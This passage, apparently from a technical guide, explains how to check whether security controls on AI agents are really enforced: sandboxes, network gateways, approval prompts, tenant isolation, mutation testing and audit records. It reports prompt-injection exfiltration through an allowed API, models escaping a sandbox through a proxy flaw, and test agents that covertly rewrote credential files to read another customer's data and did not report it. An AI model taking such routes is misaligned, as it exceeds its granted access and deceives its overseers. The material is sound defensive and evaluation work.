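A correct rule does nothing until a component loads it. In Kubernetes, a network plugin carries out the policies, and the documentation warns that creating a NetworkPolicy without a controller that implements it "will have no effect". The cluster stores the rule and displays it on request, but traffic flows as before. minikube runs a small cluster on a developer's own computer, and its *Network Policy* documentation states that a default installation does not support these policies. A developer could therefore write E1 as a NetworkPolicy, apply it successfully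 and have no restriction. The developer could detect this by checking the list of the cluster's components, which would contain no plugin able to enforce the rule.

Components can also load a rule too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, its coding agent, and three of them involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the agent read a project's settings at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so a command that a stranger had placed in those settings ran first. Anthropic fixed this by postponing reading such settings until the user accepts the prompt. The equivalent for E1 is a sandbox that starts a few seconds before its gateway rule takes effect, which would show up as a connection to an unlisted host in those seconds.

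Some settings come from outside the company. A supplier that offers a connector through the Model Context Protocol can label a tool as read-only, and a harness could use that label to decide which calls need approval. But the label is only the supplier's description and does not prevent the tool from writing. Because a remote tool can change after approval, Anthropic advises customers to distrust tools from outside its reviewed directory and to run them on fake data first. If a call to a "read-only" tool changes a record in the test account, the label is wrong.

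### Every route, and the power to refuse

Many working rules do not meet the reference monitor's requirement that every access be checked. Even with a suitable plugin, Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on, whatever addresses the rule lists. If that machine also hosts a proxy or an administrative service, an agent in the pod might use it to reach the outside.

A rule can cover less than it once did even though its text stays the same. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, and its local connectors originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic later moved the connectors onto the user's own system because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and prone to break when it updated, and some needed local programs such as databases. The network rule reads the same as before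 the move and still restricts the network access of code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine, but the connectors now make their own connections from outside it. For E1, such a route would appear as traffic in the cloud provider's network record that has no matching entry in the gateway's log.

Approval settings have the same weakness. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of 89 applicable vulnerabilities (34.8 per cent) across eight agents remained under the strictest usable non-interactive approval settings, because some routes skipped the policy check or the policy did not cover the operation. The study replayed only flaws already found under looser settings, so the figure is not a general failure rate for approvals. Still, a reviewer could find every approval setting at its strictest and be wrong about what the agent can do.

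A gateway may check every connection without being able to block any. Engineers often start a new gateway rule in monitoring mode, which logs violations but lets them through, so that a mistake in the rule does not interrupt customers' work. If nobody later switches the rule to blocking mode, the log will contain violations alongside transfers that succeeded. A gateway may also forward traffic unchecked when the service that decides whether to allow it is slow to respond, which leaves connections in the log with no recorded decision.

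A setting is even weaker evidence of enforcement when a person has to do the refusing. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, and this is a risk for A1 too.

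A control can fail to serve its purpose even when all six links hold. Claude Cowork's list of approved hosts included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files through that API to a stranger's Anthropic account. The filter correctly allowed the traffic because the destination was on the list. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a grant of every function available at that host. It fixed the problem by adding a proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. For E1, a reviewer should therefore ask what an agent could do at each approved host.

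### Anthropic's test environments

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) discloses a wider gap between a declared boundary and the real one. In the tests it covers, a model tries to break into simulated computers. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given machines in the tests a live internet connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment, and says neither company knew about the connection.

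Anthropic found the problem by reviewing transcripts. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its own models' escape on 21 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its runs for signs of internet access. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained such access. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which the open connection had led to unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

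The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A boundary can therefore stay open for months and cause visible harm in very few runs, so an incident log with few or no entries is weak evidence that the boundary is closed. Anthropic lists several measures that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including validating every internet path before the tests began and monitoring the logs live. Both check the effect directly, so they would work whichever link had broken.

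The disclosure is Anthropic's own account of its failure, and at the time the company was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The disclosure does not include the network settings, so an outsider cannot tell whether the rule was wrong, in the wrong place or missing.

The example company faces the same risk wherever a supplier builds part of a boundary. If a hosting firm manages the route out of the sandbox, the company and the firm could each assume that the other has closed it. E1's row in the register should list the party that closes the route and the evidence that it has done so.

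### What settings can prove

E1 holds only if every link in the chain holds, so a single broken link refutes E1, but an intact link does not settle whether E1 is true. A setting is therefore better evidence that a control fails than that it works.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al.) describes an agent whose tool list allows it to send email to any domain and configures an approval step. The agent's task involves only one outside lawyer, so the list proves that the permission is too broad. The list cannot show whether the emails sent in March met the approval policy, because it contains no record of emails.

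Settings can also show that a mechanism is absent. *CNI plugin does not support network policies*, from the monitoring software vendor Datadog, documents an automated check that flags clusters whose network plugin, such as Flannel, cannot enforce network policies. If E1 depended only on a NetworkPolicy in such a cluster, this check would refute E1 before any agent ran. E1 might still hold if the company also filtered traffic outside the cluster, so a team has to rule out other components that do the same job before it marks a control as not implemented.

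A permission is harder to call too broad when there is no written limit to compare it with, because someone has to judge what the task needs. The CatchBench benchmark tests this judgement on 1,187 agent configurations. Its overall F1 scores (0.654 for the five rules and 0.601 for flagging everything) combine precision P, the share of flagged permissions that really are excessive, with recall R, the share of excessive permissions that the method flags:

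F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Flagging everything has a recall of 1, so its score implies that about 43 per cent of the permissions were excessive. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 0.910 for the five rules, which implies a precision of about 51 per cent. A reviewer who relied on the rules would still have to look at about 77 of every 100 permissions. Nearly half of those would be false alarms, and the reviewer would miss 9 per cent of the excessive permissions.

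The overall scores also conceal large differences between the six sources of data.

| Source | How the researchers decided what was excessive | F1, flagging everything | F1, five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two language models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Two language models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Two language models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | The user's tool counted as needed, the attacker's tools as excessive | 0.750 | 0.961 |
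| sweagent | The agent did not use the permission in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | The researchers had added the excess themselves | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The scores for flagging every permission vary because the share of excessive permissions varies, from about 8 per cent in n8n to about 62 per cent in the synthetic set. A high score on injecagent, such as the 0.961, is weak evidence of a method's judgement because every configuration there lists the needed tool first. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, scored 1.000. Zhao and colleagues treat the synthetic scores with the same caution. On mcp, one large server determines the result. On sweagent, the labels mark a permission as unneeded if one run did not use it, even though another run might.

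The best evidence about the rules therefore comes from crewai and n8n, where the rules beat the baseline by 0.06 and 0.26 respectively. However, agreement between the models that supplied the labels was also lowest on these two sources. A language model that had no part in the labelling did somewhat better than the rules overall, scoring 0.695 against 0.648 on the configurations that both assessed. A security team can reasonably use such methods to decide which permissions to question first, but should not revoke permissions based on these methods alone.

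### How far configuration checks can go

One argument for configuration checks is that they need few resources and can run all the time. CatchBench's published check covers all its configurations in about a second without calling a model, so a team could run a similar check after every change. A live test of E1 needs a sandbox, a target host and someone to interpret the result. If an engineer accidentally deletes the gateway rule, a daily comparison of settings will reveal it long before a quarterly test does.

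For some mechanisms, reading the setting is also almost enough to determine whether the control works. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scoring scheme by a developer who publishes as georgebuilds, rates enforcement strength from 0 to 4. Its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives examples for network boundaries. The last column below adds what someone who read only the settings would still not know.

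| Level | Network example | What the settings leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Unrestricted access | Little, since this layer has no control |
| 1, cooperative | A variable tells programs to use a proxy, and they can ignore it | Whether any program connects directly |
| 2, software-enforced | The system redirects all traffic to a separate proxy | Whether every route leads there, and whether the proxy has a flaw or an operator has changed it |
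| 3, kernel-enforced | The operating system's core filters connections | Whether the filter is active on this sandbox and has the right list |
| 4, structural | The sandbox has no network device | Whether this sandbox really lacks one |

At level 4, very little can go wrong after the setting takes effect, because there is no route for a component to miss. One query to the running sandbox can confirm that it has no network device. E1 cannot use this option because the company's agents need to reach some hosts. E1 could use a level 3 filter, but the basic kind works with IP addresses and ports, so someone has to keep these matched to the approved host names. K1 could reach level 4 if a service outside the sandbox added credentials to each request, because no key would then enter the sandbox. A1 is outside the scale because the guide treats human approval as a decision delegated from the sandbox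 to someone else.

The published scores need the same scrutiny as any other setting. georgebuilds had scored 26 products and described version 1.0 as awaiting community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and notes that nearly all its scores came from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The scoring guide calls such scores preliminary. For levels 3 and 4, where a setting comes closest to being sufficient, the guide says that scoring ideally requires someone to run the sandbox and try to bypass it.

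georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for its network boundary, but the guide caps any mechanism with an escape hatch at 1. According to Anthropic, a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command without it. On a strict reading of the guide, the 3 should be a 1. The person who gave the score may have considered only the network filter, which is strong when it applies.

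A real mechanism can also fail at its stated level. TechRadar rates the network boundary that OpenAI's models escaped in 2026 as probably a 2, since all permitted traffic went through one proxy. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy, which nobody could have found by reading the settings.

georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer, which is reasonable if all traffic passes through both products. If traffic can leave by several routes, the boundary is only as strong as its weakest route, so the correct score is that of the strongest mechanism on that route. For example, if the company filters sandbox traffic at level 3 but a connector on a supplier's server has no filter, taking the highest score gives E1 a 3, although the connector route scores 0.

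Configuration checks are more useful when they read a setting closer to where it takes effect. Checking the code repository covers only the written rule. Retrieving the active rules from every production gateway also covers deployment and loading, and it may reveal that a gateway has misinterpreted a rule if the gateway lists rules in the form in which it applies them. This check still cannot show whether every route passes through the gateway or whether the gateway refuses the requests it should, so E1 stays "unverified" however often the check passes. The company still runs it every hour and opens an issue whenever it fails.

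## Testing whether a control is enforced

In an enforcement test, a tester attempts what a control forbids and checks whether it happened. For E1, the tester starts a sandbox, tries to reach an unlisted host and checks whether anything arrived there. If the gateway refuses the connection, the control worked from written rule to refusal for that host and route, which nobody could have learned from the settings. But the result does not cover other routes, and a connection can fail for reasons unrelated to the gateway. Most of the work in designing a test goes into those two problems.

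### Designing the test

The team first writes down the forbidden effect in terms of the resource. For E1, the effect is data from a production sandbox reaching a host that is not on the list. Checking whether the gateway returns an error would be a worse test, because the gateway might refuse a connection only after looking up the host's name, and that lookup can itself carry data out.

The attempt should be harmless. The company can set up a host of its own, leave it off the list, and have the test send it a new random string on each run. The attempt also has to start from the same kind of sandbox the agent runs in, under the agent's user account and with its credentials and tools. A test run from an engineer's laptop may reach the internet by a different route.

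A script should usually attempt the forbidden action, because an agent may decline to. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, gave agents work for one hotel and a credential that covered three. In one arrangement, the agent named a hotel in each request to the server, which checked only that the credential covered that hotel. When an ordinary-sounding business request called for another hotel's figures, agents built on three GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15 trials. A tester who used only those models might have concluded that the server restricted agents to their own hotel. Other agents requested another hotel's figures 26 times, and the server granted every request.

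The verdict on whether a control held should come from the resource, not from the agent's report. In another setup, Baig and colleagues removed the field for naming a hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, agents then changed the file that recorded which hotel they worked for, or wrote a new one, and obtained another hotel's data. None of these agents mentioned this in their answers. The researchers found out because they took every verdict from the server's log. However, some agents borrowed another trial's session file, so the log recorded their actions under the wrong trial. Giving each trial its own random string helps, because the string identifies the trial whichever credential the agent used.

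The team repeats the attempt for every route to the resource. For E1, the routes include a connection by host name, a connection by bare IP address, a name lookup, the browser tool, the mirror from which the sandbox installs software, and each connector that accepts a web address. The team records a separate result for each route, because a control can block one and leave another open. The network diagram and the list of tools show most of the routes, but the team can't prove that it has found all of them.

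Some forbidden effects take several steps, each of which the platform permits. In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that may only look up free slots in a calendar but goes on to search email and message a colleague. They built 1,248 such workflows, of which 1,008 should have been blocked at some point. The strongest of the simpler checkers missed 509 of those 1,008. Their own checker missed none, but on workflows planned by a language model it caught 92.8 per cent, against 68.8 per cent for the strongest alternative. The test plan for E1 should therefore include at least one sequence of permitted steps with a forbidden effect, such as reading a customer's file and then posting its contents through a permitted service.

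Every test also needs a permitted action that must succeed. Otherwise a sandbox with no working network would pass E1's test. The script therefore connects to a listed host from the same sandbox just before and after the forbidden attempt, and another script confirms from outside that the unlisted host is up. Baig and colleagues acknowledged omitting this step in one case. Their live server rejected seven kinds of missing or forged credentials, but they never tried a valid one, and a server that rejected every request would have produced the same results.

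### Working through T1

The register's test for T1 covers only searches in the retrieval store. A fuller test checks whether customer A can obtain customer B's documents by any route the platform offers.

Both customers are synthetic accounts that the company owns. The team writes a few dozen documents for B, each containing a random string that occurs nowhere else and an invented fact, such as a price. The string is easy to search for exactly, and the fact can still reveal a leak when a model paraphrases a passage and drops the string. B's documents should cover the same subjects as A's, because a search engine ranks text by relevance. If A's queries were unrelated to B's documents, the search would not return those documents even with no protection in place.

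Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, ran a test of this kind with three synthetic customers, each with 100 documents and some deliberate overlap in topics. For each configuration, they sent 300 queries aimed at another customer's documents and 300 legitimate ones. Without an access filter, 98 to 100 per cent of the cross-customer queries returned another customer's text, and with the filter none did. The unfiltered test matters because it shows that the queries could find the documents when no filter was in place.

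The team then queries as A through each interface. A sample requirement in Sion and April (2026), *Who Verifies the Builder?*, states that no request by one user may return another user's document, and it covers direct requests, lists, search, pagination and export. The company's platform also has the agent's search tool and the customer API. The team should also try, as A, to reach the retrieval store directly. Arceo and Narsing found zero leakage even when the customer's software was responsible for calling the filtered search, but that software could have called the unfiltered search instead.

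After each query, the team looks for B's marks wherever A could read them.

| Place | How the test exercises it |
|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Capture the passages before the model sees them, since the model may leave some out of its answer |
| Agent's answer | Search for both the random strings and the invented facts |
| Cache | B asks a question, and A then asks exactly the same one |
| Logs | Search every log, export and error message that A can open |
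| Shared records | Link one of B's documents to a supplier that A also uses, then follow the link as A |

The cache test works only if the cache holds B's passages before A asks. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the Model Context Protocol, treats shared caches and shared indexes as ways for one customer's data to reach another. Shared records are easy to overlook. In the hotel company's database, Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one customer to another at least once, and the worst link did so in 15.72 per cent of its rows.

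Stolen or overly broad credentials need their own test cases. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes 35 attacks on the credentials for customers' separate databases. Two of the attacks succeeded. A support engineer at the example company may legitimately hold a credential for both A and B. An agent working for that engineer on A's account could then read B's documents without breaking any rule, as the agents with the three-hotel credential did. The company has to either test this case or state in writing that its claim doesn't cover it.

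The permitted actions are A and B each finding their own marks through every interface. Testing these actions needs an index of realistic size. Arceo and Narsing used one store that ran the search first and filtered the results afterwards. It never leaked, but as the store grew, other customers' documents increasingly crowded out the right ones before the filter ran. With 100 passages in the store, the customer's own relevant passages appeared in the top five every time. With 50,000, they appeared there in only 0.2 per cent of searches, yet a test that looked only for leaks would still have passed the store.

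A leak may also be rare. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports that a bug in an application's filter leaked data in 0.2 per cent of 1,000 queries, while filtering inside the database engine leaked none. If such leaks occurred at random, a test with 300 queries would have a 55 per cent chance (0.998^300) of finding none. But a filter bug often depends on a specific condition, such as a document having no recorded owner, and a test aimed at that condition would find the bug in one query.

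### Switching the control off

When T1's test passes, the team makes a copy of the platform, removes the filter that keeps customers apart, and runs the test again. B's marks should now appear in A's results. If they don't, either the test cannot detect a leak or another component is preventing one. Baig and colleagues found the first problem in their own code, where an earlier version of a check printed the same verdict whatever the query returned.

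Mutation testing extends this step to many faults. The tester makes copies of the system, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those whose fault doesn't change behaviour. According to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), Martin and colleagues first applied the method to access-control policies. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) lists standard faults for such policies, including turning a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, and giving a rule to the wrong role.

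For T1, the mutants might be these.

| Fault in the copy | Part of the test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Search ignores which customer owns a document | A's ordinary search |
| The filter covers search by meaning but not search by exact words | A's search for one of B's random strings |
| The store takes the customer's name from the text of the query | A's query that claims to come from B |
| The cache does not record whose answer it holds | A's repeat of B's question |
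| The store refuses every search | B's search for its own documents |

Only the permitted search can detect the fault in the last row. If a team skipped that search, the mutant would survive, showing the team that its test can't distinguish a secure store from one that has stopped working.

A mutant can survive a good test if another component enforces the same control. If the company deletes E1's gateway rule in a test copy and the connection still fails, a cloud firewall may be blocking it, in which case the register should list both components. To test the gateway alone, the team would also have to open the firewall in the copy. Even a perfect mutation score covers only the faults that someone chose to introduce.

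### How many clean trials are enough

A gateway with a fixed rule treats identical requests alike, so repeating one attempt 300 times adds little. Trying 300 different requests and routes is more useful.

Other controls work only some of the time, including classifiers that screen text for prompt injection, review models and instructions to the agent. The team has to measure how often the control misses a forbidden case and how often it stops a permitted one. The rate of wrongly stopped cases matters because most traffic is legitimate. If a classifier wrongly stops 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless emails, staff have 100 false alarms to review, and they may start approving stopped emails without reading them.

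Often the forbidden effect never occurs in the test, and the team wants to know what a clean record is worth. Suppose the control fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

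The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The bound means that if p were any higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent chance of lying below the bound. Researchers already use it to plan tests of agents. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computer networks, plans for a few hundred runs of each case to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1 per cent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an evaluation method with no false admissions in 20 cases. The study counted this result as safe because the bound of 13.9 per cent was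 below the 20 per cent limit it had set in advance. A company should likewise choose its tolerance before the test, taking its volume of work into account. If agents make 100,000 tool calls a month, a bound of 1 per cent is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures a month.

Baig and colleagues also tried telling agents never to retrieve another hotel's data. In 33 trials with an ordinary-looking request for such data, no agent retrieved any. The formula puts the upper bound at 8.7 per cent; the researchers give 10 per cent because they used a slightly different interval. When they instead removed the field for naming a hotel, agents could not use the tool to request another hotel's data, so there was no rate to estimate for that route. The agents that rewrote their files bypassed the tool. Rates for instructions also go out of date when a provider changes a model. An older GPT model obeyed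 a fake system message in all 18 trials, while the three newer ones ignored it in all 15.

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, and test prompts rarely are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that authors often write many prompts from a few templates. Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 variants each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template. A standard correction divides 300 by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. This leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent trials and raises the bound to roughly 3.4 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the clustering for formal reports.

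### Why the bound fails against an adversary who adapts

The zero-failure bound applies only to inputs like those the team sampled, and an attacker picks other inputs. Suppose one odd phrase defeats a classifier every time but appears in only one test prompt in a million. The team runs 300 prompts, sees no failures, and correctly reports a 1 per cent bound on the failure rate for such prompts, but an attacker who finds the phrase will succeed on every attempt.

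Adding human testers tightens the bound more slowly than the number of attempts suggests. A skilled tester who makes 100 attempts, each shaped by the previous refusal, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts are not independent. Ten such campaigns without a breach give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the chance that a campaign succeeds, and this bound applies only to attackers who resemble the testers.

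Kaur suggests asking how well a campaign distinguishes a weak system from an acceptable one. The company could have its testers attack a copy with a known flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that they report a breach in 90 per cent of campaigns against such copies but in only 10 per cent against acceptable systems. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable (a probability of 0.9) as if it has the flaw (0.1). If the testers also reported breaches in 85 per cent of campaigns against acceptable systems, the ratio would be only 1.5. The breach rate for acceptable systems is hard to measure, since nobody has a system known to be free of flaws, but a company that already keeps mutants of its platform can measure the rate for flawed copies with little extra work.

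Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. For attacks with several steps, the risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an attack of k steps in which each try at a step has a small probability p of success and the attacker has B tries in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing the attack is about Bp^k. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!. With four steps, doubling the number of tries doubles the first estimate and multiplies the second by 16.

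In their example, an agent fails ten prepared attempts at each of four steps. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the attack. The 40 failures support this claim for up to 169 attempts if the agent loses its progress after each one, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. A company can therefore use the same test results to support the claim for more attempts if it wipes the sandbox after each task, provided that nothing useful to the agent survives elsewhere.

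Both figures hold only if an agent's chance at a step never rises above what the test measured, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this condition, and an attacker who learns from refusals breaks it. For controls that must withstand such attackers, better evidence comes from a deterministic enforcement point small enough to analyse completely, as Anderson required, together with tests showing that the analysed component is the one running.

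### When the tests are wrong

Sion and April studied what happens when an AI agent writes a program and also tests it. They used three small web services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. They also used 46 seeded faults, each a deliberate change that basic tests would miss. A coding agent built each service five times and wrote its own tests for each of the 15 programs. Separate agents that had not seen the builder's conversation then wrote more tests. In the main comparison, a separate agent worked first from the specification alone, then from both the specification and the code.

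All 15 programs were correct, but the builder's tests caught an average of 85.1 per cent of the seeded faults, against 95.4 per cent for the separate agent's tests. The separate agent's tests did better on eleven faults and the builder's on one, with no difference on the other 34. The advantage didn't appear on the equipment service, where every approach using the builder's model caught the same 14 of 15 faults. In two of the documents service's faults, the program tied a payment key or a page marker to a login session instead of a user. The builder's tests never caught these in ten chances, and the separate agent's tests caught them six times. A cache that confuses sessions with customers would be the same kind of mistake in T1.

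Sion and April then used the separate agent's tests as a release gate, which blocked any program that failed one. The gate blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. The researchers' own test harness had run some tests without the inputs they needed and counted the resulting crashes as program failures. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 invalid tests attributed to the separate agents. Repairing the harness reduced the number of correct programs blocked to eight, and using only valid tests reduced it to two. One builder agent had already replied that the tests were being called without their arguments and left its program unchanged. Because none of the programs was faulty, the study could not measure how often the gate would block a faulty one.

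*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes errors in the opposite direction. Coding agents built a healthcare practice's software platform for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Other agents reviewed the code, and the operator gradually added tests and monitors. Several backup monitors checked that intermediate events had occurred but not that the backups could be restored. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One monitor misclassified long-running work as a fault and repeatedly triggered repair attempts, which disrupted the practice's operations.

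The operator came to distrust passing tests and checked them by recreating the failures they were meant to detect. The existing checks covered 69 of 84 items (82.1 per cent) from four published security references, which is fairly encouraging. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure. They studied one case using two interviews and six months of project records, and the operator they interviewed had created the process under study. The incidents are still good evidence that such errors happen, and they suggest that a test should not be able to change the system it examines.

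### Who should write the tests

Someone other than a control's builder should write its main tests, starting from the auditable claim and before reading the code. For T1, a tester outside the retrieval team would list what A must never obtain and write the first queries from that list. Someone who starts from the code tends to test what it clearly does. In Sion and April's study, the tests written from the specification alone and the later tests both caught 186 instances of faults. The specification-only tests caught another 27, and the later tests caught another seven. The agents that started from the specification were also more likely to notice questions it left open.

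The retrieval engineer who built the system should still suggest routes to test, because they know about the cache and the old export tool that the specification omits. They should also be able to dispute a test that seems wrong, and a person outside both teams should settle the dispute by reading the claim. If a coding agent maintains the retrieval store, it should receive a failing example but not the test's code, because it may otherwise learn to pass the test without fixing the fault.

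Using a fresh agent may matter more than using a different model. In the same study, a separate agent from another provider caught only 85.1 per cent of the faults, no more than the builder's tests did. That comparison involved one pair of models, so the second may have been weaker at the task. Ferris and Bonilla, whose reviewing agents came from the builder's model family, warn that reviewer and builder may miss the same problems. A fresh agent is the cheap first step for the company, and a person should approve the list of forbidden effects whichever model the agent uses.

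### Staging, production and safe test data

Tests that could do damage belong in a staging environment, a copy of the platform that serves no customers. The team can switch controls off there, introduce mutants and flood the gateway with requests. But staging may differ from production in a setting that affects the result, so a pass there is evidence about production only as far as the two match. Baig and colleagues' strongest protection, in which the database itself refused access, worked on a local copy, but the live system used a weaker form in the application. They did not present the local result as a production measurement.

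The company therefore runs the destructive tests in staging and a few harmless ones in production. T1's synthetic customers can stay in production permanently, where they share the index and cache with real customers. E1's test sends only a random string, to a host the company owns. A1's test changes the recipient to a mailbox at a domain the company owns, so if the control fails, the test message reaches nobody else. In staging, the company can test K1 by planting a fake key that grants no access and checking that the build rejects the image.

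Tests don't generally need real customers' records. The operator Ferris and Bonilla describe gave the coding agents test data and a staging system, with no access to production data. A team that must check real records can limit what it stores. Baig and colleagues tested one real user's access against a read-only copy of the live database and kept only yes-or-no results, replacement symbols and timings. The company should also tell the staff who watch for intrusions when a test will run. Afterwards, it should delete the marked documents from both the index and caches, because leftover marks could make a later test fail when nothing is currently wrong.

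### Passed, failed or inconclusive

A test can have three outcomes, and the team fixes the rule for each before the first run. T1's rule might read as follows.

| Outcome | Rule for T1 |
|---|---|
| Failed | One of B's marks appears anywhere that A can read |
| Passed | Every planned query ran, A obtained none of B's marks, and both customers found their own documents |
| Inconclusive | A obtained none of B's marks, but a query did not run, a permitted search failed, or the team could not read the records it needed |

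A test fails if even one mark leaks, even when half the other queries crashed. It passes only if every query worked and no mark leaked. Sion and April needed a third category in their harness, besides pass and fail, and they conclude that a harness should reject a test it cannot run instead of reporting that the program failed.

An inconclusive run adds no evidence about the control. If nobody has tested E1 successfully before, it stays "unverified", and the team opens an issue to repair the test. If an earlier run passed, that result stands with its original date and version. Whether an inconclusive result should delay a release is a separate decision.

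The company should count outcomes against all the tests it planned. One report on the healthcare platform calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out. If the company plans 20 tests but only 15 run, and all 15 pass, that method gives a pass rate of 100 per cent. An accurate entry would list 15 passed and five inconclusive, and name the five.

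## Checking a control against the records of what happened

The test of A1 on 2 October changed an email's recipient after a person had approved the email, and the connector still sent it. The company therefore knows that its agents could have sent unapproved emails in September, but not whether they did. Another test would only show how the connector behaves now, so the company has to check the records that components wrote in September.

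A test and a month of records can give different results without either being wrong. If every September email went to the recipient a person had approved, A1's claim is true for September, because nobody triggered the fault the test found. A1's row in the register should still read "failed", because the fault could cause harm later.

### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts for a claim that every action in a stated scope met a policy. An auditor can use these verdicts once the team has specified the claim's policy, scope, records and decision rule.

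The records contradict the claim if they show that an authenticated action within the scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The records support the claim if evidence shows that they captured every action in the scope and that each action met the policy. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

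When the records support a claim about a control, the control has the adequate operating record it needs to count as verified for that period. An untested control remains unverified if the records are not enough to decide the claim.

These verdicts are stricter than a financial auditor's opinion because Zhao and colleagues leave out two auditing practices, working from samples and tolerating errors too small to matter. Suppose the company delivered 2,000 external emails in September and one had no approval. That error rate of 0.05 per cent might satisfy a financial auditor, but the company promised in its contract that every email would be approved, so the claim is contradicted. The company can report the count beside the verdict to help customers judge how serious the failure was.

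### One month of emails

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a case close to A1. A firm's agent may read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy, P-7, requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7.

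Three components write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

If the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step, the March claim is undecidable, because configuration evidence contains no emails.

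All three records agree for an email sent on 4 March. The agent's log lists a grant. The server logged a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email met P-7, but verifying the March claim requires the same match for every other delivery.

On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but no reference to a grant, and the server's log contains no grant that covers the delivery. This one email contradicts the March claim if the server's log is complete for the whole period when someone could have issued a grant. If grants stayed valid for 30 days, for example, the log would have to reach back to early February.

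The agent's own interface wrote the record of a person confirming the email, so the record shows only that the interface logged an event under the user's account. The firm can't use it to prove that a person confirmed the email. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

For another email, the agent's log records no grant and lacks the identifier that links records of the same action. The server's log for that hour was also lost in a storage migration. The verdict is undecidable rather than a violation, because a person may have approved the email during that hour. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

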